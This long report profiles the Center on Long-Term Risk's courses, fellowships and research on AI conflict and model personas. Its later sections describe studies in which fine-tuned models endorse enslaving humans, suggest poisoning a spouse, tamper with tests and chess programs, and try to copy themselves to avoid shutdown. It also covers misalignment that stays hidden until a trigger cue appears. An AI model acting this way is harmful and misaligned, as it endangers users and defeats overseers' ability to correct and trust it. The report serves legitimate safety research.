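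DiGiovanni and colleagues show that these obstacles can be overcome under certain conditions. They construct strategies that each AI would choose for its own benefit and that leave neither side worse off than if it had given in completely. In the example, giving in means taking 40 units when the other side demands 60, so each AI would get at least 40. After a clash, the AIs could do this by taking 40 units each and wasting the remaining 20.

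The result assumes that the AIs commit at the same time and can verify each other's commitments perfectly, perhaps by reading each other's code. Each must also believe that the other won't bargain harder in response to its willingness to renegotiate. Macé and colleagues call this assumption mild, because the other side would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. It may be less mild if AIs judge each other by rough signs, such as whether an AI uses SPIs at all. DiGiovanni has since written that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so can be exploited. Participants in the conceptual stream therefore had an open problem to work on.

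One objection in the 2023 thread on AI hell was that capable AIs would discover such methods without human help. DiGiovanni largely agrees and expects AIs to use SPIs by default, but he thinks early mistakes could remove the option. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its own values without human approval. This is a reasonable safety rule, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for that case would have little downside. CLR wants to find more such examples and to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs.

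The case for working on SPIs thus rests on the fairly narrow possibility that AIs would otherwise miss a useful method and that people can do something about it now. If a conflict could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, even slightly reducing the chance of that suffering might justify a few people spending their careers on it. It is harder to say whether this work is more valuable than other work on s-risks, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely AIs are to miss the method.

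### The Center for Reducing Suffering's courses

The Center for Reducing Suffering offers a broader introduction. *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship* describes its first fellowship, a six-week course due to start in September 2024 and take two to four hours a week. The course was for people committed to reducing suffering, interested in moral philosophy and familiar with effective altruism. It didn't require knowledge of AI safety.

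The planned topics began with what s-risks are and the arguments for and against focusing on them. Later topics included worst-case AI safety, improving institutional decision-making, careers, and staying motivated and mentally healthy while working on suffering. CLR spends much less time on the opening topics. Faville wrote in November 2024 that the two courses complemented each other because CLR's would discuss a few specific risks and spend little time on the general case for prioritising s-risks.

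The session on mental health could help people who find s-risks frightening to think about, as one commenter in the 2023 thread did. In *Facing Up to the Worst*, CRS says it wants the fellowship to be a supportive place to confront severe suffering. CLR's course descriptions don't mention such support, perhaps because people considering a career in s-risks have already decided they can cope with the subject.

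CRS opened a second round for February 2026, again lasting six weeks. A listing for it, *S-risk Introductory Fellowship*, put the workload at three to four hours a week. That summer CRS also offered *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics*, a course with about 50 to 60 places. Participants spent one week on whether happiness can outweigh suffering and another on objections to suffering-focused views. They reached large-scale risks only in the fifth week. The course ran at the same time as CLR's SPI programme for three weeks in August, but the two shared almost no material.

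CRS hoped that its fellowship would prepare people for CLR's. When someone asked whether graduates of the CRS fellowship could skip the Foundations Course and go straight to the seminars, CLR said no, because the fellowship didn't cover some of the risks that CLR prioritises in enough detail. A newcomer would need roughly 60 to 75 hours to complete BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, the CRS fellowship and CLR's Fundamentals Program. CLR doesn't require applicants to its summer research fellowship to take any of these courses, but it recommends the Fundamentals Program so that they know what the work involves before they start.

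## CLR's research fellowship and affiliate posts

Most of the researchers the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has hired in recent years first worked there as summer fellows, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship* page. A fellow spends about two months on a research project under the supervision of a CLR researcher or, occasionally, an outside expert. Since 2025 CLR has also encouraged applications from people who want to do AI safety experiments but know little about its work on s-risks. In June 2026 it launched a second programme, for people who already work on s-risks and want a salary while they follow their own ideas.

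### The 2026 fellowship

The 2026 round began on 29 June and lasted eight weeks. CLR paid £4,925 a month, or about £9,000 for the whole fellowship, and covered travel and visa costs for people who moved to London. It preferred fellows to work from its London office but was willing to discuss remote or part-time arrangements.

The main subject was model personas, especially how language models develop traits such as spite, sadism or a desire to punish. Fellows could take a question from CLR's list, propose their own, or join a project a CLR researcher had already started. CLR would also take people to work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and at most one person on macrostrategy, which here meant studying when attempts to reduce s-risks succeed and when they backfire.

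The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes four selection stages, which took two months from the first deadline to the final decisions. CLR doesn't explain what each stage is meant to measure, but the tasks give a fairly good idea.

The first was a form that applicants could finish in five minutes if they skipped the optional questions. A form that short can do little more than screen people on their background and stated interests. Its main advantage is that applying takes almost no effort.

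Applicants who passed the previous stage then spent one to three hours answering long-form questions. CLR looks for curiosity, independent thinking, a willingness to work in poorly explored areas, and caution with information that could be dangerous if it spread. A CV shows little of this, so the written answers were probably CLR's first real evidence of how an applicant thinks.

The third stage was a research test of about eight hours, for which CLR paid £350. The test is the most direct check on whether someone can do the work. It also helps people without impressive credentials, since CLR has no minimum formal qualifications. The payment makes it easier for someone with a job or children to give up a day.

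The last stage was an interview by video call. Candidates for empirical work presented their test results, so CLR could ask why they had chosen their method and how confident they were in their findings. An applicant who completed every earlier stage would have spent about nine to eleven hours before the interview. The same application form covered CLR's permanent research jobs.

None of these stages required applicants to have decided that s-risks should be the top priority. CLR asked for "alignment with our mission or strong interest in one of our above priority areas", so an interest in model personas could be enough. But CLR said it mainly wanted people who were seriously considering a move into s-risk research, and would probably set a higher bar for everyone else. The exception was the macrostrategy place, for which CLR wanted someone who already cared a lot about s-risks and knew CLR's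 work.

For the empirical places, CLR wanted research experience, preferably with language models. It counted university projects, independent work and earlier fellowships such as MATS. Someone could therefore take BlueDot's technical course, spend a summer at MATS, and join CLR with the right skills for its experiments, having barely studied s-risks. CLR can benefit from training that other organisations provide, but only if applicants find out about its fellowship.

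### What CLR used to ask of applicants

Earlier rounds were harder for an outsider to enter. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expected the first form to take two to three hours "if you are already familiar with our work". It presumably took other applicants longer. Those who passed this stage wrote a research proposal of up to two pages and two shorter sketches of other projects. CLR expected this to take up to 12 hours and paid £400 for it. An interview followed.

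CLR kept much the same process for the next two years. It gave significant weight to whether a mentor wanted to supervise the proposed project, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship 2023* (2023). This makes sense when fellows choose their own projects, but it favours people who already know the subject. Applicants need some idea of which questions are open to write a good proposal on reducing s-risks, and CLR had left much of its research unpublished. A test probably depends less on such knowledge, though that would vary with the task.

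CLR replaced the proposal with the test in 2025. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025) explains that CLR also shortened the first form to encourage applications from people who were less familiar with its work but interested in empirical AI safety. CLR welcomed newcomers again in the 2026 round.

CLR had never required every fellow to prioritise s-risks. In 2022 and 2023 it described four kinds of people who had often taken part:

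- students, some still at school, with a strong focus on s-risks
- people thinking of changing careers to research s-risks
- people with a strong focus on s-risks who planned to work elsewhere
- experienced researchers, such as those with a partly finished PhD, whose interests overlapped with CLR's

Only the last group explicitly included people who didn't strongly prioritise s-risks. In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk asked students for a strong interest in s-risks instead of a strong focus on them. It made a larger change in 2025, when it let people with programming skills and an interest in language models apply on much the same basis as the experienced researchers.

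Meanwhile the technical requirements rose. Until 2025 CLR told applicants that many past fellows had little or no research experience. That year it wanted programmers for its empirical work, but said that research experience with language models was helpful but not essential. In 2026 it mainly wanted people with research experience, although other evidence of technical skill could substitute, and it no longer mentioned past fellows' inexperience. A philosophy student who had thought about s-risks for years might have found it harder to get a place in 2026 than in 2022, while an engineer who had never thought about them would have found it easier.

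The mentors' interests changed too. Of the six who offered to supervise fellows in 2023, only Jesse Clifton listed tests for language models. The others mostly offered game theory, decision theory, and cooperation between agents who never interact. In 2024, three of the eight mentors put such tests at or near the top of their lists, two worked on the game theory of AI conflict, and one, David Althaus, studied malevolent and fanatical people. By 2025 CLR expected most fellows to run experiments.

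The Center on Long-Term Risk planned that year to focus on an "externally legible" research programme, one whose value people outside CLR could readily see. CLR's wish to gain expertise with language models also helps explain the change in recruitment. Gloor had pointed out in 2023 that s-risk researchers often lacked expertise in machine learning, and it is probably quicker to interest a machine learning researcher in s-risks than to teach a moral philosopher machine learning.

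Such fellows may learn about personas, do good work, and leave without any particular interest in s-risks. Their research might still be useful, but the field would have to keep finding new people to replace them. CLR's preference for applicants who are considering a career change seems a reasonable way to limit this problem.

### Applications and places

Applications more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, while the number of offers hardly changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* gives the figures for the first round, and CLR usually published each later round's figures when it advertised the next one.

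| Round | Applications | Offers | Offers as a share of applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 67 | 11 | 16% | 9 |
| 2021 | 79 | 13 | 16% | 14 |
| 2022 | 81 | 10 | 12% | 9 |
| 2023 | 174 | 13 | 7% | 10 |
| 2024 | 219 | 10 | 5% | No figure |
| 2025 | A record | No figure | No figure | 4 |
| 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | 8 |

There were more fellows than offers in 2021 because two people had postponed their places from the year before.

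Applications more than doubled in 2023, which is surprising because CLR was short of money. It could tell applicants only that they would earn between £1,800 and £4,000 a month, and it warned that it might take as few as three people. Rapidly growing interest in AI safety at the time may explain much of the increase, and so may better advertising.

If "record" means more than the 219 applications of 2024, CLR accepted fewer than 2 percent of applicants in 2025, when it took four fellows. That rate is in line with the most selective fellowships in AI safety. Comparing it with earlier years is a little unfair, though, because the five-minute form attracts casual applicants who would not have spent three hours on the old one.

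CLR deliberately kept the 2025 group small. It had warned that it would probably make two to four offers, and might make none, because it had few people available as mentors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) adds that a small group allowed better mentoring and a higher standard of admission. At least that year, then, CLR was turning people away because it lacked mentors. More introductory courses on s-risks would have brought in more applicants without adding any places.

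Taylor (2025), in *Summer Update 2025*, reported that three of that year's four fellows, Anders Cairns-Woodruff, Arun Jose and Daniel Tan, worked on model personas. The fourth, Matt Hampton, worked on how to tell which attempts to reduce s-risks are reliable and when to make them.

CLR doubled the number of fellows to eight in 2026 but kept a similar division of subjects. It announced that summer that six were working on personas, one on SPIs and one on macrostrategy. In both years, three-quarters of the fellows worked on personas, the subject closest to mainstream AI safety research. The SPI fellow, Ching Lam Choi, had a mentor from outside CLR, Nathaniel Sauerberg. Using outside mentors is one way to take more fellows without hiring more staff, but few people know enough about SPIs to supervise a fellow.

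CLR called its 2025 fellowship the fifth, both in its plans for that year and in its annual review, but it was the sixth. CLR first ran the fellowship in 2020 and lists a round for every year since, which makes 2026 the seventh. Clifton had correctly described the 2023 round as the fourth. Anyone who relies on the annual review to work out how many people have taken part will leave out one year's fellows.

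### What fellows did next

CLR describes career development as the fellowship's main purpose. It often encourages fellows to learn and experiment instead of producing polished papers, and some have started their main project more than a month after arriving. In an eight-week fellowship, that leaves less than half the time for the project. The first round lasted three months, which gave fellows more time to recover from false starts.

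Fellows seem to have liked the fellowship. Ten of the 14 people in the 2021 round answered CLR's survey, and all ten gave the top score when asked whether they were glad they had taken part. Eight thought the fellowship had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But the survey wasn't anonymous, and several respondents had a job, a grant or a trial with CLR at the time. The four who didn't reply may also have been less enthusiastic.

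Hiring is better evidence of what the fellowship does for CLR. For early-career applicants, the fellowship was in effect a long and fairly well-paid job trial. The first nine fellowships led directly to at least four hires and two grants. Three people from the 2021 round took permanent posts, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. CLR also received 64 applications for its researcher job that year. By early 2022 it had made one offer and was considering two more, all to people who had completed the fellowship.

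Former fellows have also reached senior positions at CLR. Tristan Cook took part in 2021 and became managing director in 2025, and Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research. Warncke says the fellowship was the first time he seriously engaged with s-risks, so it can bring in people who were not already committed. However, he already had ties to CLR before he became a fellow. In May 2024 the CLR Fund, which makes grants for s-risk research, paid him £3,200 for a project with CLR's staff.

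Daniel Tan's case shows how easily people can move between CLR and the rest of AI safety. During his 2025 fellowship he developed the work that became inoculation prompting, a way of influencing what models learn from their training, and began a collaboration with the UK government's AI Security Institute. CLR then hired him for its empirical team. Since May 2026 he has been on sabbatical with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, and the move may become permanent. Another team's interest in him reflects well on the fellowship, but his departure leaves CLR with one fewer person for its own experiments.

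Others left sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) named four organisations that had taken on former fellows:

- the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which both work on AI safety
- Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors

After the 2022 fellowship round, Hjalmar Wijk went to the Alignment Research Center and Mia Taylor joined CLR. Lewis Hammond returned to his doctorate after the 2021 round and worked part-time for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which CLR staff had helped to set up. Michael Aird, a 2020 fellow, became a senior manager at Rethink Priorities. In a testimonial that CLR published with its 2022 appeal for donations, he said he had drawn on CLR's example when he helped to design a fellowship.

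CLR chose to publicise these cases and has not released a full list of where fellows went, so the number who still work on s-risks is unknown. It is also hard to say how many would have entered the field without the fellowship, especially in the early rounds, when most applicants were already interested in s-risks. CLR presented the moves to other organisations as a reason to donate, since they benefit people who care about the long-term future in general. A donor who cares mainly about s-risks might find this less persuasive, unless the former fellows still care about s-risks in their new jobs.

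### Research affiliates

Through its affiliates programme, CLR funds only researchers whose work already aims to reduce s-risks, and it is most interested in agential s-risks from advanced AI. A machine learning researcher with no particular interest in s-risks could get a place on the fellowship but not an affiliate post.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026) offers a one-year employment contract, which both sides can agree to renew. CLR adjusts the salary for location and personal circumstances. Affiliates can work part-time, ideally at least a quarter of full-time hours, and can keep a post at another institution. CLR prefers affiliates based in London or the San Francisco Bay Area but considers people elsewhere.

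Affiliates choose their own topics, hours and collaborators. Each has a research manager, whom they normally meet weekly for advice. Every quarter they write a report on their progress and plans, discuss it with CLR, and receive written comments. CLR describes these reviews as light, but renewal of the post depends on the quality of the research and what it contributes.

Applicants need a substantial research direction of their own, examples of earlier work, and a considered view of how the research would reduce s-risks. CLR expects them to know about as much as people who have completed its Fundamentals Program. They apply through a form, with no test or fixed timetable. CLR reads the submissions from time to time and contacts the people it wants to talk to.

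CLR particularly wants affiliates for research programmes outside its main subjects, and for risky ideas that need time to develop. This partly makes up for how narrow its other work has become, since someone who thinks CLR is wrong to concentrate on personas and SPIs can now take a salary from CLR to work on something else. CLR is also interested in using AI to speed up conceptual research, which could matter a great deal to a field with so few people.

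Four affiliates had joined by November 2026, and CLR was looking for more:

| Affiliate | Research | Earlier role at CLR |
|---|---|---|
| James Faville | AI conflict, and acausal interactions, in which agents take account of each other's choices without any contact | Community-building staff |
| Matthew Hampton | Conceptual and macrostrategy research on worst-case risks | Summer fellow, 2025 |
| John Massey | Macrostrategy, and criticism of existing proposals | None mentioned |
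| Niki Dupuis | Linking CLR's theories to concrete accounts of how AI might develop | None mentioned |

All four do conceptual work, whereas six of the eight summer fellows ran experiments. CLR now seems to recruit experimenters from among people with AI safety experience, whether or not they know much about s-risks, and independent theorists from among people who already know s-risks well.

Two of the four already had ties to CLR. That is unsurprising in the first months of a programme with such specific requirements, and four people are too few to establish a pattern. Hampton's case shows how someone can stay in the field between posts. After his summer 2025 fellowship, he received $5,000 in February 2026 to model the conditions under which particular harmful scenarios could arise, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page. He became an affiliate later that year, while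 studying for a master's degree at the University of Chicago.

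## The research that reached the wider field

CLR's courses and fellowships take only a few people at a time, but two lines of its research have reached many people who never applied to either. The older one is about conflict between AI systems. The newer one is about how language models pick up malicious traits, and it led to a new training method. Researchers at Anthropic developed the same method at the same time, and the company has since used it on its own models.

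### Cooperative AI

Besides credible commitments, Clifton's 2019 agenda covered ways for AI systems to bargain without fighting. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, it also covered the question of whether existing learning algorithms can learn to cooperate when each player gains by being selfish. Clifton had looked for problems that mattered especially for s-risks and that people not focused on s-risks would also find valuable.

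The following year, CLR staff gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and several research institutes (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). In 2021 Clifton and five co-authors, including the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, wrote a paper on how disagreement about norms can stop AI systems from cooperating. According to CLR, it appeared at a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

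That year the field also got its own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). CLR was advising CERR on its grants and received about $1.24 million from it in 2021. An early list of prospective trustees published by CAIF included Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired CLR's board, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CERR has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. Clifton, who led CLR until January 2025, now works at Macroscopic and is a trustee of CAIF.

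CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) are still separate charities, and CLR can't take much of the credit for the field of cooperative AI. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, traces CAIF's creation to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper by Dafoe and others. CAIF's trustees include senior scientists at Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Their aims also differ. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to "improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all", and its mission statement doesn't mention s-risks. It shares CLR's worry about threats, though. CAIF points out that an AI able to commit to a fair deal could also commit to a coercive threat, so it prefers research that improves cooperation more than it improves deception or coercion. A researcher with a CAIF grant could do the work CLR would want without thinking about astronomical suffering. CAIF could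 also reasonably fund work that makes everyday cooperation more productive, which would do little about s-risks.

CAIF has also helped pay for CLR's research on language models, but this is weak evidence that outsiders value CLR's work, because the two organisations have shared a funder and several people. The response to CLR's research on personas is better evidence, because much of that response came from AI companies with looser ties to CLR or none.

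### Spite, sadism and punitiveness

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) looks for traits that would make a powerful AI more likely to create suffering on purpose. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* calls them "s-risk conducive properties" and gives spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as examples. CLR used to concentrate on measuring such traits in AI systems in conflict. It now mainly studies how these traits arise and how to prevent them, and it includes motives unrelated to conflict.

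An AI that is indifferent to people might kill everyone to get resources, but it would have no particular reason to make anything suffer. A sadistic AI would have a reason to keep its victims alive or to create more of them. A punitive AI might keep hurting an enemy long after the punishment had stopped deterring anyone.

Spite, a willingness to lose something to hurt someone else, would also make fights harder to avoid. In the bargaining example used earlier for safe Pareto improvements, an AI that gives in gets 40 units while its rival gets 60, and a fight leaves each with −100. Suppose an AI values each outcome at its own result minus *s* times its rival's. Giving in is then worth 40 − 60*s* to it, and fighting is worth −100 + 100*s*. If *s* is above 0.875, the AI would rather fight. Above 1, it would even reject a deal that replaced the fight with 20 units each, because it cares more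 about its rival's losses than about its own gains.

Ordinary training might accidentally make a model spiteful. In unpublished work, CLR has studied whether this happens when a model is trained on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Helping yourself in such a game always hurts your opponent by the same amount, so the training rewards both motives equally.

CLR studies these traits through personas, which its *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) describes as bundles of traits that tend to go together. For instance, a language model learns from human writing that people who cheat often lie too, so training it to cheat may also make it lie. The researchers admit that studying personas is a bet on powerful AI resembling today's models. Heavy reinforcement learning might give every capable AI whichever traits work best, regardless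 of the character it started with, or superintelligent AI might have personas that people can't understand.

### The emergent misalignment experiment

Researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, found the best-known evidence for this view by accident while studying whether language models can describe their own tendencies. They had trained a model to write insecure code, and they asked it to rate that code's security from 1 to 100. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model rated the code at 15 and then its own alignment at only 40, which made the researchers suspect something was wrong.

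Niels Warncke of CLR was a lead author of the resulting paper, which Jan Betley and colleagues posted in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The data contained no warning that the code was unsafe. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

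When the researchers asked about other subjects, the model unexpectedly suggested that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called this behaviour emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of a larger set. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected set.

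Several comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

| Training data | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with no explanation | Misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time |
| Secure code | No emergent misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user requests for educational purposes | None found in 2025 |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions |
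| Numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | Emergent misalignment |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another group, highlights the results for secure and educational code. The secure-code result shows that training on code alone doesn't cause misalignment. The educational result matters more for the persona account, because the code is just as unsafe but the assistant has an innocent reason to write it. What a model learns from bad behaviour seems to depend partly on what kind of character would behave that way.

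Other groups soon reproduced the effect. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025)). The researchers traced the change to a "misaligned persona" and found that further fine-tuning could reverse it. The effect also appears across companies and model generations. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen series.

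This is still some way from an AI that would cause an s-risk. The models mostly gave nasty answers to short questions, and at other times answered the same questions decently. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that they were "not coherent". The experiment shows that malice can appear without anyone intending it, but not that a model would act on it consistently over a long plan.

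### Harmless cheating

A developer is unlikely to train a model on thousands of security flaws by mistake. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly, is a more realistic danger because it already happens in ordinary training. One OpenAI model, for example, learned to change the tests for its code instead of fixing the bugs.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this could also lead to broader misalignment. Mia Taylor was CLR's interim research director at the time. The team built 1,073 short dialogues in which a user sets a task and explains how they will mark it. In one, the user wants a glossary of financial terms and will count the entries, so the assistant pads it with near-duplicates such as "Asset" and "Financial Asset". The researchers filtered out dialogues with harmful or dishonest content, which left only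 petty cheating.

After training on the dialogues, GPT-4.1 tried to cheat in 94 percent of chess games by interfering with the chess program. It also produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and, when told it would be shut down, sometimes tried to copy itself to safety. Its overall rate of misaligned answers was lower than for models trained on insecure code. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, the paper's summary on LessWrong, adds that training on cheating in coding tasks alone did not cause the wider misalignment. This is mildly reassuring, since companies do much of their reinforcement learning on code. But the effect persisted when the team mixed in a large amount of honest data.

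The team used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Real reward hacking usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from its score. The tasks were also easier than those on which models cheat in practice.

### How inoculation prompting works

If bad training examples can change a model's whole character, developers need a way to use imperfect data without that side effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposed a counterintuitive method in which developers tell the model during training to do the thing it shouldn't learn.

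Their simplest demonstration used maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A developer might want the capitals but not the Spanish.

1. Keep the questions and answers as they are.
2. Put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example.
3. Fine-tune the model on this data in the normal way.
4. Remove the instruction and ask the model new questions in English.

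A model trained without the instruction answers new questions in capitalised Spanish. A model inoculated against Spanish answers in English, still often in capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead produces a model that answers in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

The probable explanation is that training changes a model most where the example answers surprise it. A common measure of surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the answer. If a model would reply to an English question in Spanish only 1 percent of the time, the surprise is about 4.6, and training pushes the model strongly towards speaking Spanish in general. If the instruction raises the probability to 90 percent, the surprise falls to about 0.1 and the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

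Another experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

For emergent misalignment, the team used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The last dataset contains nothing harmful, but training on it still made models misaligned. The inoculated models continued to write insecure code because the instruction targeted general malice, not the code. For insecure code, the team also tried a more specific instruction, in which they told the model that its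 code often contained a subtle error. This also worked, but a closely matched instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

Later tests show the size of the effect more clearly. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent in three fairly small models. Inoculation prompting works less well on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes. A model can stop agreeing without giving the right answer, and in *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculation rarely led models to correct the mistake.

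### Anthropic's work on the same idea

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a team in Anthropic's fellows programme, developed the method at the same time and published it under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They credit the CLR team with the name. They trained models on code that cheated its tests, with an instruction to cheat, and the models wrote proper solutions once the instruction was removed. They also found a way to choose an instruction that takes little compute, which is to try several on the model before training and pick the one that produces the most bad behaviour.

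Anthropic later studied reward hacking in a more realistic setting. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Learning to cheat led to deception and sabotage, and strict instructions not to cheat made this worse, probably because a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban also learns to disobey. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic found inoculation effective against both the cheating and the misalignment that followed.

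Anthropic has since used the method in the reinforcement learning of its commercial models, according to a 2026 paper by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues that tests how robust the method is. It is probably the idea from CLR's staff that has spread furthest. But Anthropic's fellows had the same idea independently, so the company might well have adopted it without CLR. CLR has a stronger claim to credit for showing early on that inoculation works against emergent misalignment.

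*Inoculation Prompting*, the CLR paper by Tan and colleagues, was a poster at ICLR 2026, another major machine learning conference. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where one of the co-authors works, lists the paper on its website.

### When inoculation only hides a trait

Some of the best criticism of inoculation prompting came from CLR itself. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) pointed out that a fixed instruction tells the model to expect the bad trait, as intended, but also puts the same phrase in front of every training example. The model may simply learn to show everything it was taught when that phrase is present, an effect they call conditionalization. If researchers then remove the phrase for the test, the bad trait seems to have gone, and the wanted trait may go with it.

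They looked for it in seven experimental set-ups from the two original papers. In one, they taught a model to give playful answers in French while inoculating against playfulness. A single fixed instruction suppressed the French as well. When they used thousands of different wordings instead, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. In most of the other set-ups, though, varying the wording also brought back much of the bad trait.

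They also tried instructions that had nothing to do with the traits, such as facts about honey or the planet Venus. These should do nothing if inoculation works only by making the bad trait less surprising. In a few experiments they worked as well as real inoculation, but in the Spanish set-up they suppressed nothing. Riché and Warncke concluded that the original results were right in direction, but that part of the effect, they couldn't say how large, came from the change of prompt between training and testing. Their own results are uncertain too, because they used fairly weak models and ran each condition only once. In the 2026 test on three small models, inoculation reduced misalignment more than placebo instructions did.

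In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found a related problem with three proposed fixes for emergent misalignment, including inoculation. Tan was again a co-author and listed CLR among his affiliations. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

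Code produced a bigger gap. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the training data, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was prompted to format them as Python text. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which a user wants insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after that training, but only when the test questions contained similar cues. The original team had missed this because its test questions lacked those cues.

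With inoculation, the cue can be the instruction itself, a harmless sentence that resembles it, or even one with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but didn't disappear when the training data came from the model's own answers or included its reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

This is a serious weakness for s-risks because a powerful AI would face far more situations than anyone could test, and a malicious persona that appears only in some of them could still do enormous harm. In one recent CLR project on this problem, listed in its *Research overview*, researchers trained clearly safe examples under a variety of ordinary prompts instead of inoculating everything. This reduced the leak to the level of a model trained on clean data, and it worked even when only 5 percent of the examples were known to be safe.

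### Mentoring in SPAR

CLR also spreads these methods by teaching them. At the end of 2025 it planned to work more with the wider AI safety community, partly by joining other organisations' mentorship programmes. Its three SPAR projects in the first half of 2026 had 15 mentees, almost twice as many people as CLR's own summer fellowship that year.

One group looked for patterns in how models behave outside the situations they were trained in. Another built a benchmark for selective learning, in which a model learns the wanted traits from a dataset without the unwanted ones. The third tried to improve inoculation prompting. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects all three projects to lead to publications.

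This takes few resources and helps CLR get more research done and meet people it might later hire. Mentees get training and perhaps a first paper in a popular area.

### Did the concern spread with the methods?

One could see this as a success for research that doesn't depend on unusual moral views. People can be alarmed by a chatbot that recommends poison without giving suffering special weight. Taylor, who led the reward hacking paper, explained when she left CLR in August 2025 that she did not hold suffering-focused views herself (Taylor). Warncke, Riché and Tan recommended persona research to LessWrong's readers because they thought it probably reduces both existential risks and s-risks.

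A less flattering view is that other researchers took the methods and left the concern behind. The documents themselves give this some support:

| Document | Does it mention s-risks? |
|---|---|
| CLR's persona agenda | Yes, as the main reason for the work |
| CLR's case for persona research, on LessWrong | Yes, alongside existential risk |
| *School of Reward Hacks*, abstract and introduction | No |
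| CLR's inoculation paper, main text | No |
| Anthropic fellows' summary of their inoculation paper | No |
| CLR's post on conditionalization | No |
| *Conditional misalignment*, abstract and introduction | No |
| CAIF's mission statement | No |

CLR's own technical papers leave out s-risks, so unsurprisingly the papers that build on them do too. Technical papers often say little about their authors' deeper motives, and some researchers who cite CLR's work surely know its purpose. But readers who come across inoculation prompting in these papers won't learn about s-risks from them.

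Both views are probably right, and the loss often doesn't matter. If inoculation makes Anthropic's models less likely to become malicious, it reduces s-risks whether or not anyone at Anthropic was thinking about them.

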